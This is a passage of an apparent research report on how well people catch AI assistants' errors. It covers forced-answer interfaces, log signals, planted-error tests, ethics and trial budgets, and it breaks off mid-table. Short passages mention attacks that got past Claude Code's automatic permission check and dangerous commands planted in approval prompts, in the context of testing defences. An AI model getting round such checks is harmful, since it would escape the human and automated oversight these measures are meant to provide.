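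A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result less clear. The adjusted odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the control group, although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. The analysis also showed people as more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, when their raw scores show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. The analysis would then favour the assumptions question, but the published results don't show which of the two the model predicted.

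In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 employees of a large company answer eight questions about matters such as leave and travel, using a reference document and a reply suggested by a language model. Half of the suggestions were plausible but had no basis in the document. On half of their tasks, participants had to write their own reply first, had to read the document first, or saw the passages most similar to the AI's reply highlighted, depending on their group.

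Unsupported suggestions lowered the quality of the final replies, and none of the three aids significantly reduced the damage. This null result is weak evidence against forced thinking, because there was little overreliance to prevent. Participants used the AI's text in 92% of tasks when it was sound, but in only 13% when it was not (about 18 tasks in the whole study).

Some participants had a correct answer but added the AI's wrong one to it. In a reply about booking a hotel for a private trip, one person kept the AI's statement that the company credit card was fine, then added the correct instruction to use a personal card. Answering first had worked in the meal task partly because people had to choose between two ingredients. A writer can keep both answers, so an interface for text should probably also ask the user which of two conflicting statements is right.

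Ashktorab and colleagues also noticed that people who had to write first on some tasks used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks without that requirement, compared with 42% for the highlighting group when the highlighting was absent. With about 11 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). But if the difference is real, removing a forcing step may lead people to rely on the AI more than they otherwise would, and a forced group could look worse just after the step is removed.

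### Showing evidence, or both sides of the argument

Other aids leave more of the judgement to the user without making her do anything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them with no help. Online raters had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, which is error detection in the sense used here. A second AI system searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Each group of raters saw a different selection of this material. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the second system's confidence was lowest and only about 60% of its verdicts were right.

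Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 79% of the time when the checker's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters (64% compared with 62%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right around 85% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved judgements when the checker was right without harming them when it was wrong.

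The advantage did not last. In a later wave with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer clearly affected accuracy, and the fullest version of the help now lowered it on the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice, though weaker raters may also have left the pool. Either way, a developer can't assume that an aid that helps in the first week will still help in the third month.

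In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy, having the AI argue for both answers. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a GPT-3.5 model whose first answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for each answer.

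People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model's answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. They got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, while always accepting the model's answers would have scored 75%. The researchers had not planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance.

The arguments may mainly have made people more suspicious. A participant who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would on average have ended at about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Recchia and colleagues found no sign that the arguments lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Participants' stated confidence also matched their results less well when they had seen both arguments.

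In their main study, which was published in 2026 and lasted several weeks, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions with GPT-4's answers and let them research online. Half also received further questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to test its answer. These brought no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. An interface that makes people look things up can therefore increase their confidence in a wrong answer.

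### A crutch or a lesson

All these results describe people who still had the aid. If the paralegal catches more errors only while she has to answer first, her improvement depends on the interface, as it would on a hospital checklist. A firm might be happy with that as long as it controls the interface. But she will lose the benefit when she uses another tool or the vendor redesigns this one.

Trattner names two quantities that people easily confuse. The *epistemic transfer effect* is the effect of earlier practice on later judgements of new claims, made without the AI. The *tool-removal cost* is the immediate difference in performance with and without the tool, for people with the same history. A large removal cost does not mean that anyone has lost skill, just as a person who reads less well without glasses has not forgotten how to read. The same distinction applies when the tool is a forcing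 step and the assistant stays on.

Some evidence suggests that forced thinking teaches people something. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) cites experiments in which people who tried to answer a question before looking it up remembered the answer better than people who looked it up at once. Most of the experiments that steered learners towards explanations or their own work also support this. Trattner also describes a study in which people who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with an alternative did better alone immediately afterwards than people who saw one-sided explanations. But remembering an answer, or making a good choice alone, is different from noticing that an assistant's answer is wrong.

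The closest tests of retention concern fact-checking. In the eight-day study that Trattner reports, seeing the evidence before the verdict brought no clear advantage, but the AI was always right, so nobody had practised rejecting it. *Althea* (2026) compares people who received one of two kinds of AI help with people who searched alone and people who had no checking task, and tests them again after about ten days. *Althea* specifies in advance that if only the people who searched alone kept their gains, this would mean the AI's benefit did not last once the AI was removed.

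Ten days is still short compared with months of work. Rani and colleagues' participants did not improve over four weeks of AI help. The researchers call for trials of assistants that question users instead of telling them the answer, and for tests of whether skills recover once the AI is gone. They note that in other fields, some skills returned after people stopped using a tool, but others did not.

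### A trial that removes the forcing step

A developer could answer the question with three randomly assigned groups, each using the same assistant for three months.

- The ordinary group sees the assistant's output at once.
- The forcing group has to answer a short question before some of the outputs appear. For a contract summary, the question might be "When must notice of non-renewal be given?"
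- The forcing-plus-feedback group does the same and also learns, for a few outputs a week that specialists have already checked, whether it was right to accept them.

Users learn little without feedback, so the feedback should show them where the error was and how they could have found it. It should also cover correct outputs, or it will teach users to be suspicious. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes judging such teaching by how well users can predict a model's errors, instead of by how accurate the person and the AI are together. Evaluators could add a few questions to each test where users predict the model's errors.

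After three months, the developer removes the forcing step and the feedback. Within a week, everyone takes two tests, one with the forcing step and one without, on separate days and in random order. The ordinary group gets a short introduction to the step before the tests. The following catch rates are invented, with all groups wrongly flagging 15% of correct outputs.

| Previous three months | Test without the step | Test with the step |
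|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 50% | 64% |
| Forcing | 51% | 65% |
| Forcing plus feedback | 61% | 68% |

Everyone in a column took the same kind of test, so differences within a column come from the previous three months, while differences within a row come from the step itself. The step adds 14 points even for people who have never used it before, but three months of forcing add only one point. A developer who compared the forcing group's 65% with the ordinary group's 50% would have credited users with a skill they did not have. Forcing plus feedback leaves a gain of 11 points after the step is removed.

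That last result would still not show that forcing helped, since feedback alone might have done as well. Adding a fourth group with feedback and no forcing would settle this, but it would require recruiting a third more people. If the developer can run only three groups, it should at least attribute any success to the combination of forcing and feedback.

A month later, everyone takes another test without the step. Part of the test covers new kinds of error, to see whether people have learned how to check the assistant's work or only to look for the kinds of error they were taught. If the feedback covered false facts and faulty calculations, the new errors could be omissions and false reports of completed work. Omissions may be harder for everyone to spot than false facts, so evaluators should vary which kinds of error they leave out of the feedback for different users. Users will still come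 across these errors in their work, so the errors are new only in that the feedback didn't cover them.

Some items can be partly familiar. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) builds practice claims around one rule, such as checking whether a study's participants are the people the claim is about. For example, a trial of a drink in trained athletes is weak evidence of how it affects people who don't train. The test then applies the same rule to another topic. For the paralegal, a partly familiar item might be a wrong notice period in a lease when all her feedback had concerned supply contracts.

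The possible results lead to different conclusions. Each row of the table compares a group with the ordinary group on tests without the forcing step.

| Result after removal | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Neither forcing group catches more errors, though the step raises catches when it is on screen | The step is a crutch, useful only while it is there |
| Only the group with feedback catches more | Users need to see the right answers, and forcing alone taught them little |
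| Both forcing groups catch more, by similar amounts | Thinking first was good practice even without feedback |
| Catches rise for familiar errors but not for new kinds | Users have learned this assistant's habits and may need new lessons after a model update |
| Catches rise for both | Users have learned a more general way of checking |
| Catches and false alarms rise together | Users have become more suspicious, and may be no better at telling right from wrong |
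| Catches are lower in the first week but level a month later | Users relaxed when the effort ended, then recovered |
| Catches are lower at both tests | Users had come to depend on the step to tell them when to think |

Several of these patterns depend on finding no difference, so this trial needs an equivalence margin too.

### Habituation and the off switch

A forcing step could also fail while it is still in place. In the first week, the paralegal reads the contract to find the renewal date. By the tenth week, she may just enter "see summary", much as Bainbridge's plant operators could log readings without noticing what they were. The experiments on forcing were too short to show how quickly this happens. If the step isn't helping users catch more errors at month three, evaluators need to know whether it never worked or whether users stopped engaging with it.

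Answering first gives evaluators a small test of the user's skill each time, which waiting and clicking do not. If the paralegal's first answers are right 80% of the time in January and 40% in March, on contracts of similar difficulty, she has probably stopped trying or lost some skill. Identical answers and very short times would suggest that she has stopped trying. Evaluators can also give everyone a short test with the step each month and check whether its benefit shrinks only in the groups that use the step daily.

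The design may leave users with too little to think about. In the subtask interface that Shi and colleagues tested, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks on one set of factual questions, and in most sessions the rater had nothing left to answer. A developer could check for this in a pilot with a few dozen users before spending three months on the design.

Some users turn the step off. One participant who had to write first told Ashktorab and colleagues that editing someone else's work is easier than starting from scratch, and Buçinca and colleagues expect products with forcing steps to lose users to products without them. People who enjoy thinking liked forcing less than the ordinary designs, so some of those who gain most from the step might be among the first to disable it. If the trial lets users disable the step, evaluators should still count those who do in their assigned group, so that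 the result measures the effect of releasing the step as an option.

Forcing users to think about only some outputs would make the step easier to tolerate. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest reserving it for outputs on which the AI has low confidence, and Buçinca and colleagues for cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This may be sensible in a finished product, but it would spoil the trial because users would learn to take a question as a sign that the output is probably wrong, and no question as a sign that it is safe. They would then have even less reason to look for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

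The trial should therefore require the thinking step on a random sample of outputs, perhaps one in ten. Evaluators can then compare each user's decisions with and without the step throughout the three months. They should also compare the forcing group's decisions on outputs without the step to the ordinary group's decisions. If the forcing group catches fewer errors on those outputs, its members are saving their attention for the outputs with the step.

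## What product logs and planted errors can add

Product logs cover all users, not just those who agree to take a test, and take up none of their time. A developer can use them to see when someone corrects the assistant, asks for a source, edits or undoes its work, or approves its next step, and when someone interrupts an *agent*, an assistant that carries out actions such as running commands. Any of these events can mean that the user caught an error, but each has other common causes.

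| Event in the log | A caught error | Another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The user points out a wrong date | The assistant was right and the user is mistaken |
| Request for a source | The user doubts a claim | The user needs a reference for a footnote |
| Edit | The user replaces a wrong figure | The user prefers different wording |
| Reversion | The user undoes faulty code | The user no longer wants the feature |
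| Interruption | The user stops an agent that is changing the wrong file | The agent is too slow |
| Refused approval | The user blocks a harmful command | The user would rather run it herself |

### Why logs do not give a catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, a developer needs to know how many errors users caught and how many there were. Suppose the paralegal's log shows that she corrected 5 of 100 summaries. She may have caught 5 errors out of 6, or 5 out of 20. The developer can't tell which from the log, because nobody labelled the errors she missed.

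The count of caught errors is also incomplete, because logs miss what a user does outside the product. She may compare a summary with a paper contract, ask a colleague, or fix a date after pasting the text into another program. Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude*, a guide for people who train staff, notes that its own data has this gap, since a user can look at Claude's edits to a file or run a test without typing anything the company could count as checking. Looking can also miss errors, because a report that reads well can still cite the wrong source.

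Experts can estimate how many errors users missed by checking a random sample of the outputs that users accepted. Suppose users flag 30 of 1,000 outputs, and all 30 contain errors. Experts check 300 of the other 970 and find 12 errors, or 4%. That suggests users missed about 39 errors in the 970, so they caught 30 of about 69, or about 44%. The sample is small, so the true catch rate could be from about 31% to 60%. It could also be higher if users fixed some of the errors they hadn't flagged outside the product.

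Such an audit requires permission to read people's work, which developers often lack. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through a privacy-protecting tool. A researcher writes a question, an AI model answers it for each conversation, and the researcher sees only the totals. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and these mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. A developer who wants to count corrections this way should first test the classifier on conversations users have agreed to share.

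### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic has published more product-log data than the other sources discussed here. Its AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. In 12% of them, Claude made something such as a document or a program. Users in these conversations stated their goal clearly more often than users in the rest (by 14.7 percentage points), but checked facts less often (by 3.7 points) and pointed out missing context less often (by 5.2 points).

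Polished work may discourage people from checking it. But Anthropic notes that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may have tested the result elsewhere. People can test a program by running it, but to check a paragraph of history they have to look things up or ask.

The index also found that users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined its work over several exchanges. Anthropic recommends refining partly for this reason. However, longer conversations give users more chances to question Claude, so the comparison doesn't show that refining makes them more critical.

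Anthropic later extended the index to more than 50,000 conversations, including some with its agents. According to *Getting good at Claude*, people who had used Claude for longer were better at describing what they wanted, but they visibly evaluated its answers no more than newer users did. This is the most direct log evidence on whether checking improves with experience, though experienced users may have learned to check in ways that don't show up in the logs.

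The results look more encouraging in Anthropic's March 2026 study, where long-standing users' conversations were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users', depending on the adjustments. But Claude judged success, and it could count a conversation as successful when the user accepted a wrong answer and left satisfied. A rising success rate might therefore conceal growing overreliance.

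For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise in about 400,000 programming sessions, partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Sessions by users rated as novices ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher.

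Corrections are a poor way to track a person's expertise over months, though they may be a reasonable sign of it within one session. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If part of that drop came from newer models making fewer mistakes, users would have had less to correct even if their skill hadn't changed.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

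In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for permission by default before it acted, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

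Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be better at judging when to step in. But the figures are also consistent with people no longer reviewing individual steps and noticing only the problems that become obvious.

Suppose experienced users stop 40 errors in every 1,000 turns, 30 by interrupting and 10 by refusing a step. They caught 80% of the errors if Claude made 50 in those turns, but 25% if they had moved on to harder projects where it made 160. The log would contain the same 40 stops in both cases.

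Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic lists other explanations, including harder tasks and the default settings of the time, which pushed beginners towards approving each step. The people compared also differ. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had used Claude Code very heavily for at most five months. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A rise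 or fall in interruptions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many errors Claude made.

Approval rates have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% suggests that many people click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were safe.

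### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

More detailed logs might help if some patterns of behaviour reliably accompany missed errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues looked for such patterns among 77 people in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). Participants used GPT-4 to help them rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to include plausible falsehoods and defend them. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

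For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted falsehoods left in the final answer. For the ranking task, they compared each person's performance with and without the model. They then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and found five patterns.

- In trip planning, people who overrelied pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once. The others pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
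- People who relied less began the article and trip tasks by reading the instructions closely.
- In the ranking task, people who overrelied returned to the model's answer for each item. The others read it once and then ranked several items by themselves.
- In the article task, people who overrelied scrolled quickly to large blocks of text and copied them, while the others made small, precise edits.
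- Some people who overrelied on the ranking paused, asked the model a sceptical question, and accepted its answer anyway.

The last pattern is a problem for any measure that counts questions as checking. One participant asked "But there is no air on the moon?", which a classifier might well record as questioning the model's reasoning. Another described arguing with the model until "it convinced me". Only nine people showed this pattern, but it is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which fluent arguments persuaded students to abandon correct answers.

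The link between pasting and overreliance is partly built into the measure. Pasting a paragraph also pastes its errors, so someone who writes everything herself can score well without recognising any of them. The researchers also gave each person one overreliance score per task and applied it to every stretch of activity, so they can't tell whether people were pasting when they missed an error. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and some may have pasted because they were short of time. The researchers conclude that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

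### One log pattern, two opposite meanings

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) shows the limits of logs. This unusually long study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops them from using AI when they practise there. Yao linked 2,480 of them to the rosters of two elite contests, one for university teams and one for school pupils. Both contests prohibit AI in their supervised finals.

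Yao could not see who used AI, so he built a score from the practice records. Users scored higher if they solved more problems at the first attempt, needed fewer attempts per problem and made fewer quick retries. Someone might score higher by pasting in code from an assistant or by becoming a better programmer. The shift towards this pattern also did not closely match the timing of GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release.

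Among users not on the elite rosters, those whose score was one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship for users on the rosters. In the university contest, people who had started competing after Copilot appeared, and whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern, belonged to teams that did better without AI. This association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

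Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise more effectively, and that qualifying rounds without AI filter out the first kind. The data can't confirm this, because he observed neither the AI use nor the effort behind it. Both outcomes also concern unaided skill rather than catching an assistant's errors. But the study shows why a developer can't assume that a log pattern means the same thing for everyone. Similar practice patterns went with slower progress in one group and better results in another, and Yao could not have known this from the practice records alone.

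### Calibrating logs with a test

A developer could borrow this approach by testing a random sample of users for error detection and comparing their scores with their logs. The logs can then help to estimate the average catch rate of everyone else. For a log measure *x*, such as the share of answers for which a user opens a source, the estimate is

*y* = *y*ₛ + *b*(*x* − *x*ₛ)

Here *y*ₛ and *x*ₛ are the average catch rate and the average log measure in the tested sample, *x* is the average log measure among all users, and *b* is how much the catch rate rises within the sample for each additional point of the log measure. Suppose 500 tested users catch 55% of errors and open a source for 20% of answers, while all users open one for 16%. If *b* is 0.5, the estimated catch rate for all users is 55 + 0.5 × (16 − 20), or 53%.

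The gain in precision depends on how strongly the log measure correlates with test scores. If the correlation is *r*, the standard error is √(1 − *r*²) times what the test alone would give. If scores have a standard deviation of 19 points, testing 500 users gives a standard error of 0.85 points. A correlation of 0.3 lowers this only to 0.81, while a correlation of 0.7 lowers it to 0.61. Combining several log measures in a model can raise the correlation, but the developer should check that correlation on tested users whose scores were not used to build the model.

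Even a good model's predictions would be too imprecise to judge individuals fairly. With a correlation of 0.5, they would typically be off by about 16 points for a single person, so an employer should not use them to decide whose work needs supervision. The correction also works only for differences that appear in the logs. If careful people are more likely to agree to be tested, and the logs don't show their care, the estimate will still be too high.

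The calibration can also go out of date. Suppose a redesign displays a quotation from the source under each answer, and users then open a source for 8% of answers instead of 20%. The old formula would predict a fall of 6 points in the catch rate, although users may be checking more than before by reading the quotations. The developer needs to test a new sample after every major change to the model or interface. Between tests, a sudden change in the logs may mean that another test is due.

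To do any of this, the developer must link each participant's test score to that person's logs. Totals like those Anthropic gave the outside researchers are not enough, so participants have to agree to the link when they join.

### Planting errors where people do not expect them

Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know how many there were. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous.

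The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how often they refused safe commands. If they did so 3% of the time, as users do with permission prompts in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. That would mean they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but either refused only when very suspicious or left many prompts unread.

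Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge described, and it happened within hours rather than months. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

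Airports have planted errors in real work for decades. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or runs out of time, a message reveals whether the threat was fictional. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, 2005) examined whether such data can be used to assess individual screeners. It advised pooling many results per person, using a large and representative library of images, and allowing for each image's difficulty.

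Planted threats can reveal changes in detection that ordinary airport records would miss, because real bombs are too rare to count. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study at an international airport where some screeners worked for up to an hour without a break instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they inspected bags faster and missed more threats as time went on. A log of bags per minute would have shown the increase in speed but not the drop in detection.

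Companies do something similar when they test their staff with simulated phishing emails. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten of these to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their email password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. If a company sent the password email in January and the holiday email in July, its staff would seem to have become much worse at spotting phishing, even if their ability hadn't changed. Errors planted in an assistant's outputs would need the same control of difficulty as test items.

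Planted errors also may not teach people much. In the same trial, employees who received training after clicking failed later simulations only about two percentage points less often. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could even make people more likely to fall for the next phishing email. A button for reporting suspicious messages was more useful, because employees kept using it and together identified new attacks quickly. A similar button in an AI assistant would give developers clearer data than edits or interruptions, since a user who presses it is saying that she thinks the output is wrong.

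### The ethics of planting errors in real work

These precedents make secret planting look attractive, but it could leave some users with false answers. By planting one error in the work of each of 1,000 users, a developer could estimate their average catch rate to within about 3 points, under natural conditions and without asking anyone to sit a test. But if users caught half of the errors, 500 people would accept a false answer. If the developer revealed each error a few minutes later, and 2% of those people had already closed the program, ten would leave with a false answer that the developer gave them on purpose.

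How much harm a planted error does depends on the answer, and a developer often can't tell in advance. The harm can range from a wasted afternoon, if a museum's opening time is wrong, to an injury, if a dose is wrong. A Stanford University group, one of the outside groups that worked with Anthropic, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affected others or were hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied.

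Airport screening avoids most of this danger because the machine reveals that the bomb is fictional before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's fake commands were harmless because approving one did nothing. An error planted in text is harder to undo. A user can copy the sentence, read it aloud in a meeting or remember it, and a correction may not fully remove the impression it made.

Consent is also simpler at an airport. Screeners are employed to find threats, and they know that their machines insert false ones. Someone who asks an assistant for help expects it to try to be right, and a line in the terms of service is not meaningful consent to planted errors. The paralegal's client, who could be harmed by a wrong renewal date, has not agreed to anything. Staff may find it hard to refuse if their employer is running the study, so managers should not see individual results.

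If evaluators plant an error in a user's real work, they can't leave the *debriefing* (telling the user afterwards what was false and why) until the last test wave. The correction is also feedback, so each planted error may change the skill the evaluators are trying to track.

Secretly planting errors could damage trust even if nobody acts on them. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent staff and students a simulated phishing email about an Ebola case on campus. It later apologised for causing alarm and for possibly undermining trust in real health messages. Users who learned that some of an assistant's errors had been planted to test them might doubt its correct answers, or dismiss its natural errors as more tests. Either reaction would also distort later measurements, because how readily users flagged errors would depend partly on what they believed about the testing.

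Opt-in practice items avoid most of these problems. A user opens a separate practice area, learns that some of the outputs there are wrong, and judges material that resembles her work but that nobody will rely on. These items could appear beside the optional dashboard announced in Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026), which summarises a person's chats over the past 1 to 12 months, including how they assess Claude's answers. The summary comes from chats, so it misses the same things as other logs, but a few practice items could show the user how many errors she catches. Anthropic promises not to use the dashboard's information for anything else, so researchers would need separate permission to study the results.

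Scores on practice items, like those on any announced test, will probably overstate how many errors people catch at work. Evaluators can estimate the difference by asking some volunteers to work on invented tasks in a copy of the product. They would tell the volunteers beforehand that the study may include misleading outputs, but not when these would appear. This keeps some of the surprise of a secret error without putting false information into anyone's real work.

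The other drawback is that volunteers may be unusually careful. The developer can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of users, instead of waiting for enthusiasts to find the feature, and then using logs to compare those who accept with those who decline. If those who accept already open twice as many sources, their practice scores are a poor guide to the average user's ability until the developer adjusts for the difference.

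## A protocol that a developer could run

A developer that offers its users practice items can run a study by testing the same people again on a schedule. The claims it can make from the results depend on whether it assigned people at random and who controlled the test items. The developer of the contract assistant could choose among three levels of study, for which the prices are assumptions.

| | Recurring panel | Randomised trial | Trial held by outside researchers |
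|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | 600 | 600 |
| Test time per user | 2 hours a year | 2 hours over six months | 2 hours over six months |
| Staff time | 2.5 months | 6 months | 10 months, 8 of them outside the company |
| Cost | $53,000 a year | $131,000 | $201,000 |
| Claim it can support | Users catch more or fewer errors than they did before | One interface leaves users better at catching errors than another | The same claim, without relying on the developer's word |

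### The three levels

The panel takes a half-hour detection test every quarter, with seven faulty summaries and seven correct ones. If 84 of the 120 users remain after a year, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about eight percentage points in their catch rate. The developer couldn't tell from the panel why the rate changed, but a fall would be a good reason to pay for a trial.

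The randomised trial compares two interfaces in six steps.

1. Specialists read 300 of the assistant's summaries and find about 60 with errors. An editor corrects each of these to make a matching correct version.
2. The developer publishes its analysis plan and the rule by which it will decide between the interfaces.
3. Users give their consent and take two half-hour tests on separate days. One is the detection test. In the other, they answer questions about contracts with all AI tools closed.
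4. A lottery gives each user one of the two interfaces for six months. Both groups receive every model update on the same day.
5. In month 6, users take both kinds of test again with contracts they have not seen. Everyone sees the same plain layout, so the tests measure the lasting effects of the interfaces.
6. The developer keeps everyone in their assigned group for the analysis, applies its rule, publishes the results and tells users the right answers.

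Extra detection tests in months 1, 3 and 9 would each add up to $4,500 in test pay.

In the third version, outside researchers choose the contracts, keep the answer key, run the lottery and collect the scores. The developer supplies the two interfaces and sees no items until the trial is over. The agreement should let the researchers publish whatever they find, and let the developer remove only personal data and security details.

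Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shows the value of keeping some test items from the developer. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the automatic check in Claude Code, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tested it on other attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If Apollo had handed over all its attacks, nobody could have told whether Anthropic had improved the check or only fitted it to those attacks.

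### The budget

The pay for the randomised trial's tests is easy to calculate, but most of the money goes elsewhere.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test pay | 600 users × 4 tests × ½ hour × $15 | $18,000 |
| Recruitment and a small pilot | 600 users × $10 | $6,000 |
| Item writing | 100 hours × $50 | $5,000 |
| Labelling by specialists | 160 hours × $75 | $12,000 |
| Staff | 6 months × $15,000 | $90,000 |
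| Total | | $131,000 |

Labellers spend 75 of their 160 hours on the first 300 summaries and about 63 on another 250 from the newest model at the end of the trial. Those 250 show how often that model makes mistakes. The remaining hours are for second opinions.

Test pay is only about 14% of the trial's cost, so short tests save little. If 70% of users take the final tests, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points between the groups. Making each detection test an hour long would add $9,000 and lower the detectable difference to 4.5 points. The month 6 test would also have room for errors by the newest model. Professionals may want more than $15 an hour, though. If paralegals asked for $45, test pay would rise to $54,000 and the trial would cost $167,000.

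OpenAI has already taken part in a study on this scale, a four-week randomised experiment with the MIT Media Lab that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and in topic (personal, impersonal or anything the participant liked). The study paid $100 to each person who finished, or about $98,000 for the 981 people in the final analysis, which is more than five times the test pay in the budget above.

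The experiment measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. It did not measure users' ability to catch errors, but its organisation is a useful model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and obtained approval from an ethics board, and OpenAI removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. Like the trial of two interfaces, the experiment had no group without AI, so it could compare only versions of the product.

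Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Fang and colleagues' study, only 39% were in the final analysis, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or did not keep to their assigned mode. If only 39% of the contract assistant's users finished the detection trial, it could reliably detect a difference of 8 points but not 6. Four half-hour tests in six months should be easier to keep up than a daily task, but six months is also much longer. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence and compulsive use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so any effect in that week became part of the baseline. A detection trial should finish its baseline tests before anyone sees the new interface.

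### An invented six-month run

Every number in this example is invented. The developer's current interface, the *clause view*, shows each sentence of a summary beside the clause it came from. The developer wants to replace it with a *compact view*, which shows the summary alone and opens the contract at a click. Before the trial, it publishes this rule:

- Release the compact view if the 90% confidence interval for its effect on the catch rate lies entirely above −5 points and its false-alarm rate is no more than 5 points higher.
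- Otherwise, keep the clause view if the whole interval is below zero.
- In any other case, change nothing until a larger trial is complete.

In the fourth month, the developer releases a better model to both groups. Specialists find errors in 20% of the old model's summaries and 8% of the new one's. The detection tests use the old model's summaries throughout, so the errors are equally hard to spot before and after the release.

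| Baseline → month 6 | Clause view | Compact view |
|---|---|---|
| Users who took the final tests | 212 of 300 | 208 of 300 |
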